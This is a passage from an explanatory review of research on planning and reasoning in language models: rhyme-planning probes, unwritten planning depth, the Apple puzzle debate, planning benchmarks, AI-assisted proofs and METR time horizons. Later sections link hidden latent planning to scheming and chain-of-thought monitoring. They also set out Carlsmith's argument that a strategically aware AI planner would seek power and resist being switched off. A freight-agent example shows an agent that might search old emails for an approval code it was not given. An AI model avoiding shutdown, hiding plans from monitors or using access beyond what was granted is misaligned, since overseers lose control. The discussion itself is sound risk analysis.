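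Researchers also disagreed about where the rhyme is stored. *Where's the Plan?* examined three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, most clearly in the larger models. To test whether the models used this information, the researchers replaced the activations there with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In every other model, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it had almost no effect. Those models changed their rhyme only when the researchers replaced the activations at the last word of the first line.

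This is a clear case of a network containing information that it doesn't use. It also shows why the location matters, since replacing the activations at "fright" with those for "fear" is almost the same as changing the prompt. A model that improvised its rhyme using the first line would respond the same way as one that planned. Steering at that word is therefore good evidence of planning only if it also changes the words before the rhyme, as it did for Maar and colleagues.

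Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the steering experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering changed the rhyme only when applied at the end of the prompt, just before the model had to write the rhyming word. When Jacopin added a feature for a word at the line break, the model nearly always started the line with that word (703 of 720 samples) and did not change the rhyme. Replacing all the activations at the line break gave the intended rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with four when Jacopin changed nothing. Jacopin calls this a boundary condition on the Claude result rather than a refutation, because the models were far smaller and the features were found by a different method.

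The poetry studies suggest that a coming rhyme often slightly influences the words before it, even in small models. Much less often, a model selects a particular word at the line break and builds the line towards it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did in some poems. In experiments, Gemma-3-27B stored a rhyme at the line break rather than a particular word, which left many possible endings open. Size helps within a family of models but does not fully explain the differences between models, since Maar and colleagues could steer Gemma 2 9B at the line break, while the much larger Llama did not respond there.

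### How far ahead models can plan without writing

How far ahead a model looks depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that when models generated text from a formal grammar, their activations before the output held information about only the next few tokens, but when they searched for a path, the activations held information about much later steps. The models also kept more information about correct paths they had not taken than about unrelated decoys. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) suggests that when a model reasons in writing about an easy problem, it may have a rough idea of the answer from the start, but that this idea comes from heuristics rather than a precise plan.

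Early plans may also be unreliable. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, two models with seven and eight billion parameters guessed the heights of 60 random British adults, one after another. At first, the models' activations accounted for little of the variation in the numbers they would write eight tokens later. By the end of the list, the activations accounted for nearly 80% of it in one model and nearly all of it in the other. The researchers argue that a prompt written by a person leaves the model unsure how to continue, and that its plan settles as its own text accumulates. But this evidence comes from decoding the activations, and a repetitive list is easy to predict without any plan. The models always chose their most likely next token, which can lead to repetitive output.

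Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured more directly how many steps a model can plan without writing. Their task resembles a metro map where several lines of equal length leave a central station. The model sees a shuffled list of pairs of neighbouring stations and the name of one terminus, and must immediately name the first stop towards it. The lines look alike from the centre, so the model must use the list to trace the right one. The number of stops on each line sets the number of steps. The researchers trained each model on lines of a single length and gave feedback only on the final answer.

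| Model and conditions | Longest line with better-than-chance answers |
|---|---|
| Tiny transformer trained only on this task | 3 stops |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, further trained on the task | 3 stops |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, further trained on the task | 5 stops |
| GPT-5.4, with solved examples but no written reasoning | 7 stops |
| Best further-trained model, tested on longer lines than in training | 8 stops |
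| Models trained to write out the steps | 20 stops, the most tested |

The tiny transformer had 1.6 million parameters. GPT-4o is vastly larger but managed only two more stops. Larger models handled many lines at once much better, so the difficulty was the number of sequential steps rather than the size of the map.

Models trained directly on lines of six or more stops never did better than chance, but models trained on shorter lines could sometimes solve longer ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is discovering the method, since feedback on the final answer gives no credit for partial progress. Reinforcement learning has a similar limitation. Xu and colleagues also cite other research in which small transformers trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems managed at least 15 unwritten steps. The ceiling of five to eight steps therefore partly reflects how the models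 were trained and is not a fixed limit of the design.

If the same limits apply to other tasks, a model with a complicated plan will usually have to write it down, where people can check it. Xu and colleagues see this as support for monitoring models' chains of thought. But real tasks often contain familiar patterns and partial clues that the metro puzzle lacks, so a model may need fewer steps. Developers could also train a model to do more steps without writing them down. When the researchers taught the tiny transformer to write out its steps and then gradually removed them, it could solve lines of six stops without writing, at least when there were only two lines.

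Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found a related gap on a broader set of questions. The length of task that models can complete without written reasoning has taken about twice as long to double as the 182 days estimated earlier for software agents that can reason in writing. Redwood Research's explanation is that most improvement since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning. Some of the paper's questions test factual recall, so the trend is an imperfect measure of unwritten reasoning.

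### From a rhyme to a week's work

To plan a rhyme, the model only has to reach one word a few tokens away, in a form of writing that is common in its training data. A strategy for a week's work has many parts that depend on each other and has to change when something goes wrong, and none of these experiments found anything like that inside a network. The rhyme result shows that a next-token predictor can look beyond the next token, much as Othello-GPT showed that one can model a board, but it is weak evidence that a model can manage a long project.

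The limits on unwritten planning are also weak evidence against that ability, because an agent that works for a week can write down its plan, reread it and revise it without having to hold the whole plan in its activations.

The limits matter more for plans that a model might hide. Hanna and Ameisen connect latent planning with scheming, in which a model works towards secret goals. They found little complex planning in Qwen-3 models, which is mildly reassuring about models of that size. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, because the researchers who looked inside networks studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 2024, and open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues could test only the answers of GPT-5.4, from March 2026, the newest model in the metro experiment.

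The methods would also have to change. Most of these experiments start from a single word, such as "rabbit", and trace what led to it, but a hidden goal may never be revealed by any single word. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting from a whole action instead, for example by asking why a model made a particular suggestion. They note that few researchers have tried this.

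## 2025 to 2026: testing reasoning on hard and unfamiliar problems

By early 2025 reasoning models were scoring well on competition mathematics, but it was hard to tell how much of this came from familiarity with the problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although human competitors did better on the 2025 exam. One possible reason is that the models' training data included the older questions. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple pointed this out in *The Illusion of Thinking* and tested models on puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. The paper started a heated argument that soon reached the newspapers.

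### Four puzzles and a collapse

The best known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from the first of three pegs to the third, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a line. The fourth puzzle is a version of Blocksworld. Adding disks, people, checkers or blocks makes each puzzle longer without changing the rules, and a simulator can check every move.

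The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which shares the same base but doesn't use a long chain of thought. On the smallest puzzles, the versions without extended reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning versions did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero.

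As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, its chain of thought also became shorter, even though it had plenty of tokens left. This was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini. When the researchers put the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, it still failed at about the same number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models had not learned to solve problems in a general way.

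### The replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short paper written mostly by Claude Opus, replied to Apple's paper on 10 June. Its one undisputed objection is that Apple tested River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which cannot be solved, and counted every failure against the models.

Lawsen also argued that the models were hitting limits on answer length. The list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles with each extra disk. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token answer has room for about 12 disks. Some models stopped partway and wrote that the pattern continued. But most models failed before nine disks, well inside the limit. Lawsen acknowledged this in a corrected version and suggested that the models were cutting their answers short before the limit forced them to.

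Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct program in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen could afford only a few trials. So the models could state the method, even if they could not write out every move. This is weak evidence that they had worked out the method themselves, because the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses.

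Apple's researchers revised their paper in response. They dropped the impossible River Crossing cases and the largest towers, but the collapse remained. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, so the models had not run out of space. In River Crossing, most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. The researchers also defended not letting models run programs, arguing that a teacher who sets an integral already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student can do the working.

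### What small errors add up to

Compounding errors may explain some of the collapse. The Tower of Hanoi with *N* disks needs at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, and a single illegal move makes the solution invalid. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it solves the puzzle with probability *p* raised to the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of success if 99.9% of moves are right |
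|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

A model with the same small error rate per move at every size would therefore seem able to solve the puzzle with eight disks but not with 12. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks, which implies about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate it should succeed about 43% of the time with seven disks and 3% with nine. Apple ran about 25 attempts at each size, so a 3% success rate would often produce no successes at all. The calculation may also explain why putting the method in the prompt didn't help, since a model that already knows the method but makes slips in carrying it out gains nothing from being told it again.

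Apple's researchers replied to a related criticism, that the models failed because software picks each token partly at random. They set the temperature of DeepSeek-R1 to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. The model's accuracy still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. This shows that random selection was not the cause, but it doesn't refute the argument about accumulated errors. The most probable token can also be wrong, and one wrong choice in a thousand is enough to make a long solution fail.

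However, a constant error rate does not explain several of the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always made all 31 moves correctly with five disks. If its accuracy per move had stayed the same, its first error with eight disks should usually have come much later than move 40. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. In River Crossing, the same model usually made an error after about four moves, far too early for small errors to have added up. The calculation also does not explain why the chain of thought became shorter.

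Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. If so, success depended more on how familiar a puzzle was than on how many steps it took, which would weaken the claim that the models reason.

### A replication that partly supports each side

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To get around the output limit, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. They concluded that the output limit could not fully explain the failures. Accumulated errors still could, because the model had to get all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle right, however many requests they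 were spread over.

They also had two copies of the model take turns and discuss the puzzle. The pair did worse and began to struggle at only four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal, which looks like a failure to plan rather than a series of slips.

The River Crossing results supported the other side. When the researchers used only solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and about 200 crossings. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat for four can carry two complete pairs across and one pair can bring it back. Repeating this moves everyone in 197 crossings without separating any actor from their agent. The hard cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three, where the pairs have to split up and very few sequences work. The model succeeded least often with five pairs. A model could therefore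 fail a short puzzle that needed careful planning but solve a very long one that needed only a simple routine, so the number of moves was a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen had also argued.

### Language models against competition planners

The Apple puzzles covered a narrow range, and the models in that study were soon out of date. Corrêa and colleagues ran a broader test in November 2025 and have since added newer models. They took eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks of each kind, or 360 in total. Besides Blocksworld, the tasks include running an elevator, coordinating planetary rovers, and making sandwiches for children with allergies. These tasks are much harder than the ones in PlanBench. Blocksworld problems in PlanBench had at most five blocks, while the new ones have up to 477.

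Each model received the formal description of a task, two solved examples from other kinds of problem and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not run a program or pass the task to a classical planner. The program VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and eight gigabytes of memory for each task.

| System | Tasks solved out of 360 | Solved with obfuscated names |
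|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (a standard classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a winner of the 2023 competition) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the best classical planner, but that lead is too small to show that it is better, especially with one attempt per task. Still, its performance is clearly comparable, whereas GPT-3.5 had solved nothing. Results varied widely by type of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 sandwich tasks, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 rover tasks, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 31. Language models did best where a plan repeats a similar group of actions many times.

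The obfuscated tasks replaced every name with a random string. With this change, GPT-4.1 lost its entire advantage over GPT-3.5, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. Reasoning, as defined so far, should not depend on names that make no logical difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to meeting that standard, but it often needed a much longer chain of thought and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

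Its chain of thought shows that it often recognised the disguised problems. For example, it could recognise Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, from the structure of the rules alone. It consistently recognised four of the eight kinds of problem and never recognised the other four. With the disguise, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 on the four kinds it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the four it didn't. If its success had depended on remembering similar problems, it should have done much worse on the kinds it didn't recognise.

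The plans were also long. Several had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced a valid elevator plan with 1,729. To have even odds of getting that many steps right, a model needs an accuracy of about 99.96% per step. Moving an elevator may well be easier than moving disks, but the result shows that reasoning models are not generally limited to the few hundred moves at which accuracy collapsed in Apple's tests.

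The test did not cover optimal planning, in which the answer must be a shortest plan. Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage there. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put all the blocks on the table and then built the required towers from scratch, which is reliable but wastes moves. A model that does this has chosen a sound general method and kept track of hundreds of blocks, but it has not searched through many alternatives, as a planner must to find a shortest plan. The high score is therefore better evidence that the model can reach a goal than that it can find the shortest plan for doing so.

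The classical planners also need much less computing hardware. They solve many of these tasks within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips to run. A planner is the better choice for a company that has already written its delivery problem in formal notation.

### From the olympiad to open problems

People already knew how to solve all of these types of puzzles and planning tasks. Mathematics offers a harder test because it includes problems that nobody has solved.

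The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, partly achieves this by setting six new problems every year. In 2024, a Google DeepMind system performed at silver-medal level. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. In The Yale Review, Mitchell mentions the gold medals even while arguing that AI ability is very uneven. Since the problems were new, the systems couldn't have memorised the solutions. But the organisers choose problems that talented students can solve in a few hours with known techniques, so some of the solutions may have resembled older ones.

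In 2026 AI began to settle questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. In July, Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when polynomial functions can be reversed, as TechNews reported in *數學界天翻地覆，代數幾何 87 年懸案「雅可比猜想」遭 Claude 證偽* (2026). In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a stronger solution to Navier-Stokes, joint with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge had found with Claude.

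The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to a number *x*:

Li(*x*) = ∫ d*t* / ln *t*, taken from 2 to *x*.

If the hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate never grows faster than about √*x* × ln *x*. For *x* = one trillion, that limit is about 28 million, compared with nearly 38 billion primes up to that point. Mathematicians had checked the hypothesis in an enormous number of cases, but checking cases could not prove it for all numbers.

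Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean tests whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. People then only need to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they meant. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that within a day, several independent programs had verified the proof, and the organisations behind Lean and its main library had endorsed it.

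The second example is a question about operators, which are rules that send each point of a space to a point in that space while respecting addition and scaling. Rotating a ball moves most points but leaves its axis in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a kind of space with lengths and angles, must preserve some smaller closed subspace other than the single point zero. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a proof by Claude that the answer is no, in which Claude constructed an operator that preserves no such subspace.

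Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the Lean version, which passed three checking programs. The audit also confirmed that the theorem is about Hilbert spaces. This matters because mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class, and a model could have repeated one of them.

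### What the proofs show about reasoning

Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" can't fully explain these proofs. A model can retrieve the techniques used in a proof, as mathematicians do, but someone or something had to work out how to combine them. No text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or a counterexample on Hilbert space, and an argument that merely resembled a proof would have failed the check.

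In the work on the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This is strong evidence about a mathematician working with a model, but less direct evidence about the model itself. The invariant subspace result is more direct evidence about Claude, because an internal research model found the argument, and Anthropic's researchers read it, confirmed it and improved the presentation.

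These results also avoid a problem with chains of thought, which may not reflect how a model reached its answer. When the answer is a proof, the written steps have to be valid on their own, even if Claude found the key idea in a way it never wrote down.

Even if a model got 99.9% of lines right, it would have effectively no chance of writing 17 million correct lines in one go. But Lean reports a faulty step, and the model can try again until it passes. The models in Apple's test had no such feedback, and one illegal move ended the attempt. A model may therefore make too many errors to write out a Tower of Hanoi solution and still produce a correct proof with the help of a checker. This closely resembles the LLM-Modulo arrangement for planning, except that the model's ideas now include some that mathematicians had sought for more than a century.

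The Riemann proof is also nearly useless for learning why the hypothesis is true. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it grew to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Being unreadable doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, and AI proofs aren't always long. The paper on the invariant subspace problem has five pages.

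Famous successes show that the best systems can sometimes reason well beyond known solutions. But failed attempts rarely make the news, so it is hard to tell from these successes how often models fail at research problems. Researchers have to look at ordinary problems too to find out how dependable the ability is.

### Easy problems that models get wrong

Mitchell illustrates uneven ability with a word problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The small ones still count, so Oliver has 190. A model that uses every number in the problem may subtract five. Researchers at Apple found that adding irrelevant details like this made all the models they tested do substantially worse.

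That study tested models from 2024 and earlier, so it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026. The same is true of much of *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of hundreds of such findings. It describes models whose answers change when information is reordered or reworded without changing its meaning, and models that confuse an old value with a newer one. Some of these failures have already become less common. GPT-3 mostly failed tests of whether it could recognize that a person can hold a false belief. o1-mini passed many of the standard versions, but small changes to the wording still caused mistakes. The survey is better evidence that improvement has been uneven than that any particular failure remains.

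Mitchell argues more generally that models struggle when a task differs enough from their training data, and that benchmark scores often overstate ability because similar questions were in that data. She also warns that a system can be right for the wrong reason. One network appeared to recognise skin cancer but relied partly on the rulers that doctors tend to place next to suspicious marks. The new planning tasks and the computer-checked proofs are much less open to these criticisms. The planning results do support her view that ability is uneven, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every task in one kind of planning problem and about a third in two others.

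One of those two was Sokoban, in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. A careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible, and the mistake may not matter until much later. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 tasks, and the best classical planner solved 22. Sokoban is hard for both, but a strong model from 2026 still had more trouble with it than the planner did.

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a version of Sokoban that takes almost no planning, in which the player only has to push one box along a straight corridor to a goal. GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B all became unreliable when this took more than about 25 moves. Some repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens. The chains of thought grew longer with the corridor, so Apple's finding that models reason less on harder problems did not hold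 here.

The researchers attribute the failures mainly to counting errors. The prompt drew the corridor as rows of symbols, and a model that misjudged its length gave the wrong number of moves, which they scored as a complete failure. Access to a classical planner helped GPT-5-mini only a little, because it still had to describe the corridor to the planner and often got the length wrong. This weakness matters to anyone who relies on a model to read a text map, but it is mostly a failure to perceive the problem correctly. The study also did not include the strongest models of its time. Corrêa and colleagues described the squares of the grid in formal notation, so miscounting symbols can't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's difficulty with Sokoban.

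### Too much logic

A study from October 2026 found nearly the opposite of what the parrot view would predict. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, wrote 200 short arguments and asked models whether each conclusion followed. In some, textbook logic and ordinary judgement disagree. For instance:

- One argument starts from the fact that 2 + 2 is not 5 and concludes that if it is 5, a blue car is outside. Classical logic accepts this, because it counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true. Most people would reject it.
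- "You may have cake or fruit. Therefore, you may have cake." Most people would accept this, but it is not valid in standard formal logic.

When formal logic and ordinary judgement agreed, reasoning models were almost perfect. When they disagreed, the models tended to follow formal logic, and they accepted arguments like the one about the blue car nearly every time. Models without reasoning training were often closer to ordinary judgement if the researchers asked them to think step by step. The models followed instructions to use formal logic very well, but only partly followed instructions to answer as people naturally would.

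Whether this is a failure is debatable, because the basic question was whether one statement follows from another, and a logician would defend the textbook answer. The more worrying result is that the models could not fully switch to the everyday standard even when the instructions made it clear. An assistant that tells someone they are obliged to tell the truth or lie, because they are obliged to tell the truth, has misunderstood their question.

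A system that only repeated the most common human judgements should have favoured the everyday answers over those of formal logic. A likely explanation is that training on mathematics and other problems with checkable answers made formal logic the models' default. But Ozeki and colleagues tested only open models, from the gpt-oss, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen3 families, so the leading commercial models may behave differently. They also based the "everyday" answers on research in logic and linguistics, and have not yet checked them against the judgements of a large number of people.

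### Is it still only pattern matching?

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) give a philosophical version of the older description. They focus on abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a likely explanation, as when someone comes home to a wet lawn and infers that it rained. A language model can offer the same explanation, but they argue that it does so by continuing text according to learned probabilities, and that the result looks like reasoning because the training text contains so much human reasoning. In their view, asking a model to work step by step only makes it imitate how people write out their steps.

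Floridi and colleagues are right that a model can suggest an explanation without testing it, and a model without tools cannot inspect the lawn. In mathematics, though, a model can produce both an idea and the argument that justifies it, and Lean can confirm that the argument is valid. Mathematicians also use Lean, and people don't usually conclude from this that they can't reason. This answers a possible objection from Floridi and colleagues, that a model's need for outside software to check its work proves their point.

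The bigger difficulty is that the argument starts from how the output is generated. If every correct answer counts as a learned association because a model produces text from probabilities, no proof or plan could be evidence against the argument. It then doesn't help predict which problems a model will solve, and neither does the claim that text alone can't teach meaning.

"Pattern matching" can also mean something testable, that a model's success depends on familiar content rather than on a problem's structure. This was largely true of GPT-4 on Blocksworld. It was partly true of GPT-5, which lost a quarter of its successes when the names changed, and much less true of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The reasoning models in Apple's study probably depended on familiarity in River Crossing. In this sense, pattern matching is a matter of degree, and recent models depend on it less than earlier ones, at least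 in formal planning.

People depend on it too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* tested 142 people and 46 language models on simple questions about everyday situations. In one, Ali turns on a stove with soup on it, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. Nearly everyone chose "warmer". When the soup was on the table instead, many people and models still chose "warmer", although soup on a table cools down. People also did better at questions about directions when the landmark was a city than when it was a painting, although the logic was the same. In a second group of 70 people, many repeated their mistakes when they saw a question again, and some defended their wrong answers, so carelessness was not the main cause.

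The researchers then looked inside some of the models and found neurons that responded to the abstract structure of a situation and others that responded to its particular content. When they disturbed the content neurons, the models' answers became less like people's. This suggests that the models gave human-like answers largely by matching patterns. The researchers think people may do the same, but this remains a hypothesis because they couldn't run the experiment on human brains.

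The strongest models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, answered 87% and 90% of the questions correctly, compared with 71% for people, but their answers followed the human pattern less closely than those of some weaker models. People's sense of which questions are easy is therefore a poor guide to where such models will go wrong.

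## 2025 to 2026: agents, long tasks and what planning means for risk

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person still has to read it and decide what to do. An agent acts on its own answers, so it matters more whether its model can plan, and toward what goals.

A system that only produces text can still mislead people, repeat the prejudices in its training data or help someone build a weapon. But these harms require a person to believe or use the text, and the system doesn't adapt when people try to prevent the harm. For example, a faulty translation program doesn't try to stay in use when a company withdraws it.

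### From planning to power

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out in detail why a planning system could be dangerous in a different way. The argument is about systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability means doing better than the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or business strategy.
- Agentic planning means using models of the world to work out how to reach an objective, and then carrying out the plan.
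- Strategic awareness means that those models show fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. A system with this property could work out what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people turning it off, about as well as a person could.

AlphaGo, the Go program, has agentic planning but no strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request would have agentic planning only if it produced the plan to promote some objective of its own and then acted on it.

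For Carlsmith, a system qualifies as a planner if people can predict it well by asking what would serve its objective, whatever process runs inside the network. This is Dennett's standard rather than the mechanistic one, so the mixed findings about latent planning don't settle whether an agent qualifies. The planning can also be spread across several systems. A company could combine a system that proposes strategies, one that predicts earnings and one that predicts whether judges would find a strategy legal, and the combination could plan even if none of its parts did.

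A planner works out what its goal requires, and many different goals require the same things, such as access, money, computing power and time to finish. Getting these things becomes an instrumental goal, which a system pursues only because it helps with something else. For example, an agent that has to deliver a package needs a payment card only to book a truck. If the agent also has strategic awareness, its model of the world will include the fact that the package may not arrive if someone switches the agent off. It then has a reason to avoid interruption, even though nobody gave it survival as a goal.

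Losing control of such a system would therefore be unlike an ordinary accident. Carlsmith writes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a capable planner with the wrong objective would work against the people who wanted to stop it.

In Carlsmith's argument, a planning system causes a catastrophe only if its objectives are also faulty, people deploy it anyway, and their attempts to correct it fail. Carlsmith multiplied rough probabilities for six such steps and put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%. Carlsmith raised the estimate to above 10% a year later and calls it highly unstable.

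Carlsmith also gives reasons to doubt that useful AI will need planning and strategic awareness. People have often claimed, wrongly, that AI would need some ability because humans use it for the same task. Carlsmith writes that it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if systems without planning and strategic awareness turned out to be just as useful. There is less reason for that comfort now than in 2021, because developers now sell agents and use them for their own research.

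### One short task

Suppose a freight company asks an agent to get a package from Paris to London by Friday for no more than €300. The model chooses one action on each pass through the agent's loop.

| Pass | What the model works out and chooses | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It needs a truck, so it searches for departures before Friday | Wednesday for €280, Thursday for €240 |
| 2 | Thursday is cheaper and still in time, so it books that one | the truck is full |
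| 3 | Wednesday is within the budget, so it books that one | the site asks for a manager's approval code |
| 4 | It asks the manager for the code | the code |
| 5 | It enters the code | booking confirmed |

After the second pass, the model changes its plan without anyone telling it to, which is the advantage of an agent over a plan written in advance.

An instrumental goal appears in the fourth pass, when the agent needs the code. It could ask the manager, or it could search the company's old emails for a code that someone used last month. Searching might be quicker, and the request did not forbid it. Whether an agent does this depends on how its developer trained the model and whether the software lets it open the emails.

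### How long a task can be

METR has the best-known measure of how well agents cope with longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

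chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to do the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, used 228 tasks and gave these estimates:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
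| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

On these figures, the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In March METR corrected a calculation error that affected the estimates, so they are approximate, but no plausible correction would remove the rise from minutes to hours.

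A 50% success rate is too low for most work. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, with an older set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. An 80% success rate therefore required tasks about a tenth as long. Those two points imply a *k* of about 0.58, which gives the rest of the curve relating success rate to task length.

| Time a person needs | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
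|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The curve is shallow partly because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. So a user who learns which tasks an agent can do may see a much higher success rate than the average.

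A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person. The human times used to rate tasks are those of newcomers, such as freelancers who have never seen the project. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. However, a typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. Success at a long task is therefore fairly good evidence that an agent can revise a plan.

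On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. The best models were failing so few tasks that the test could no longer measure how far ahead they were.

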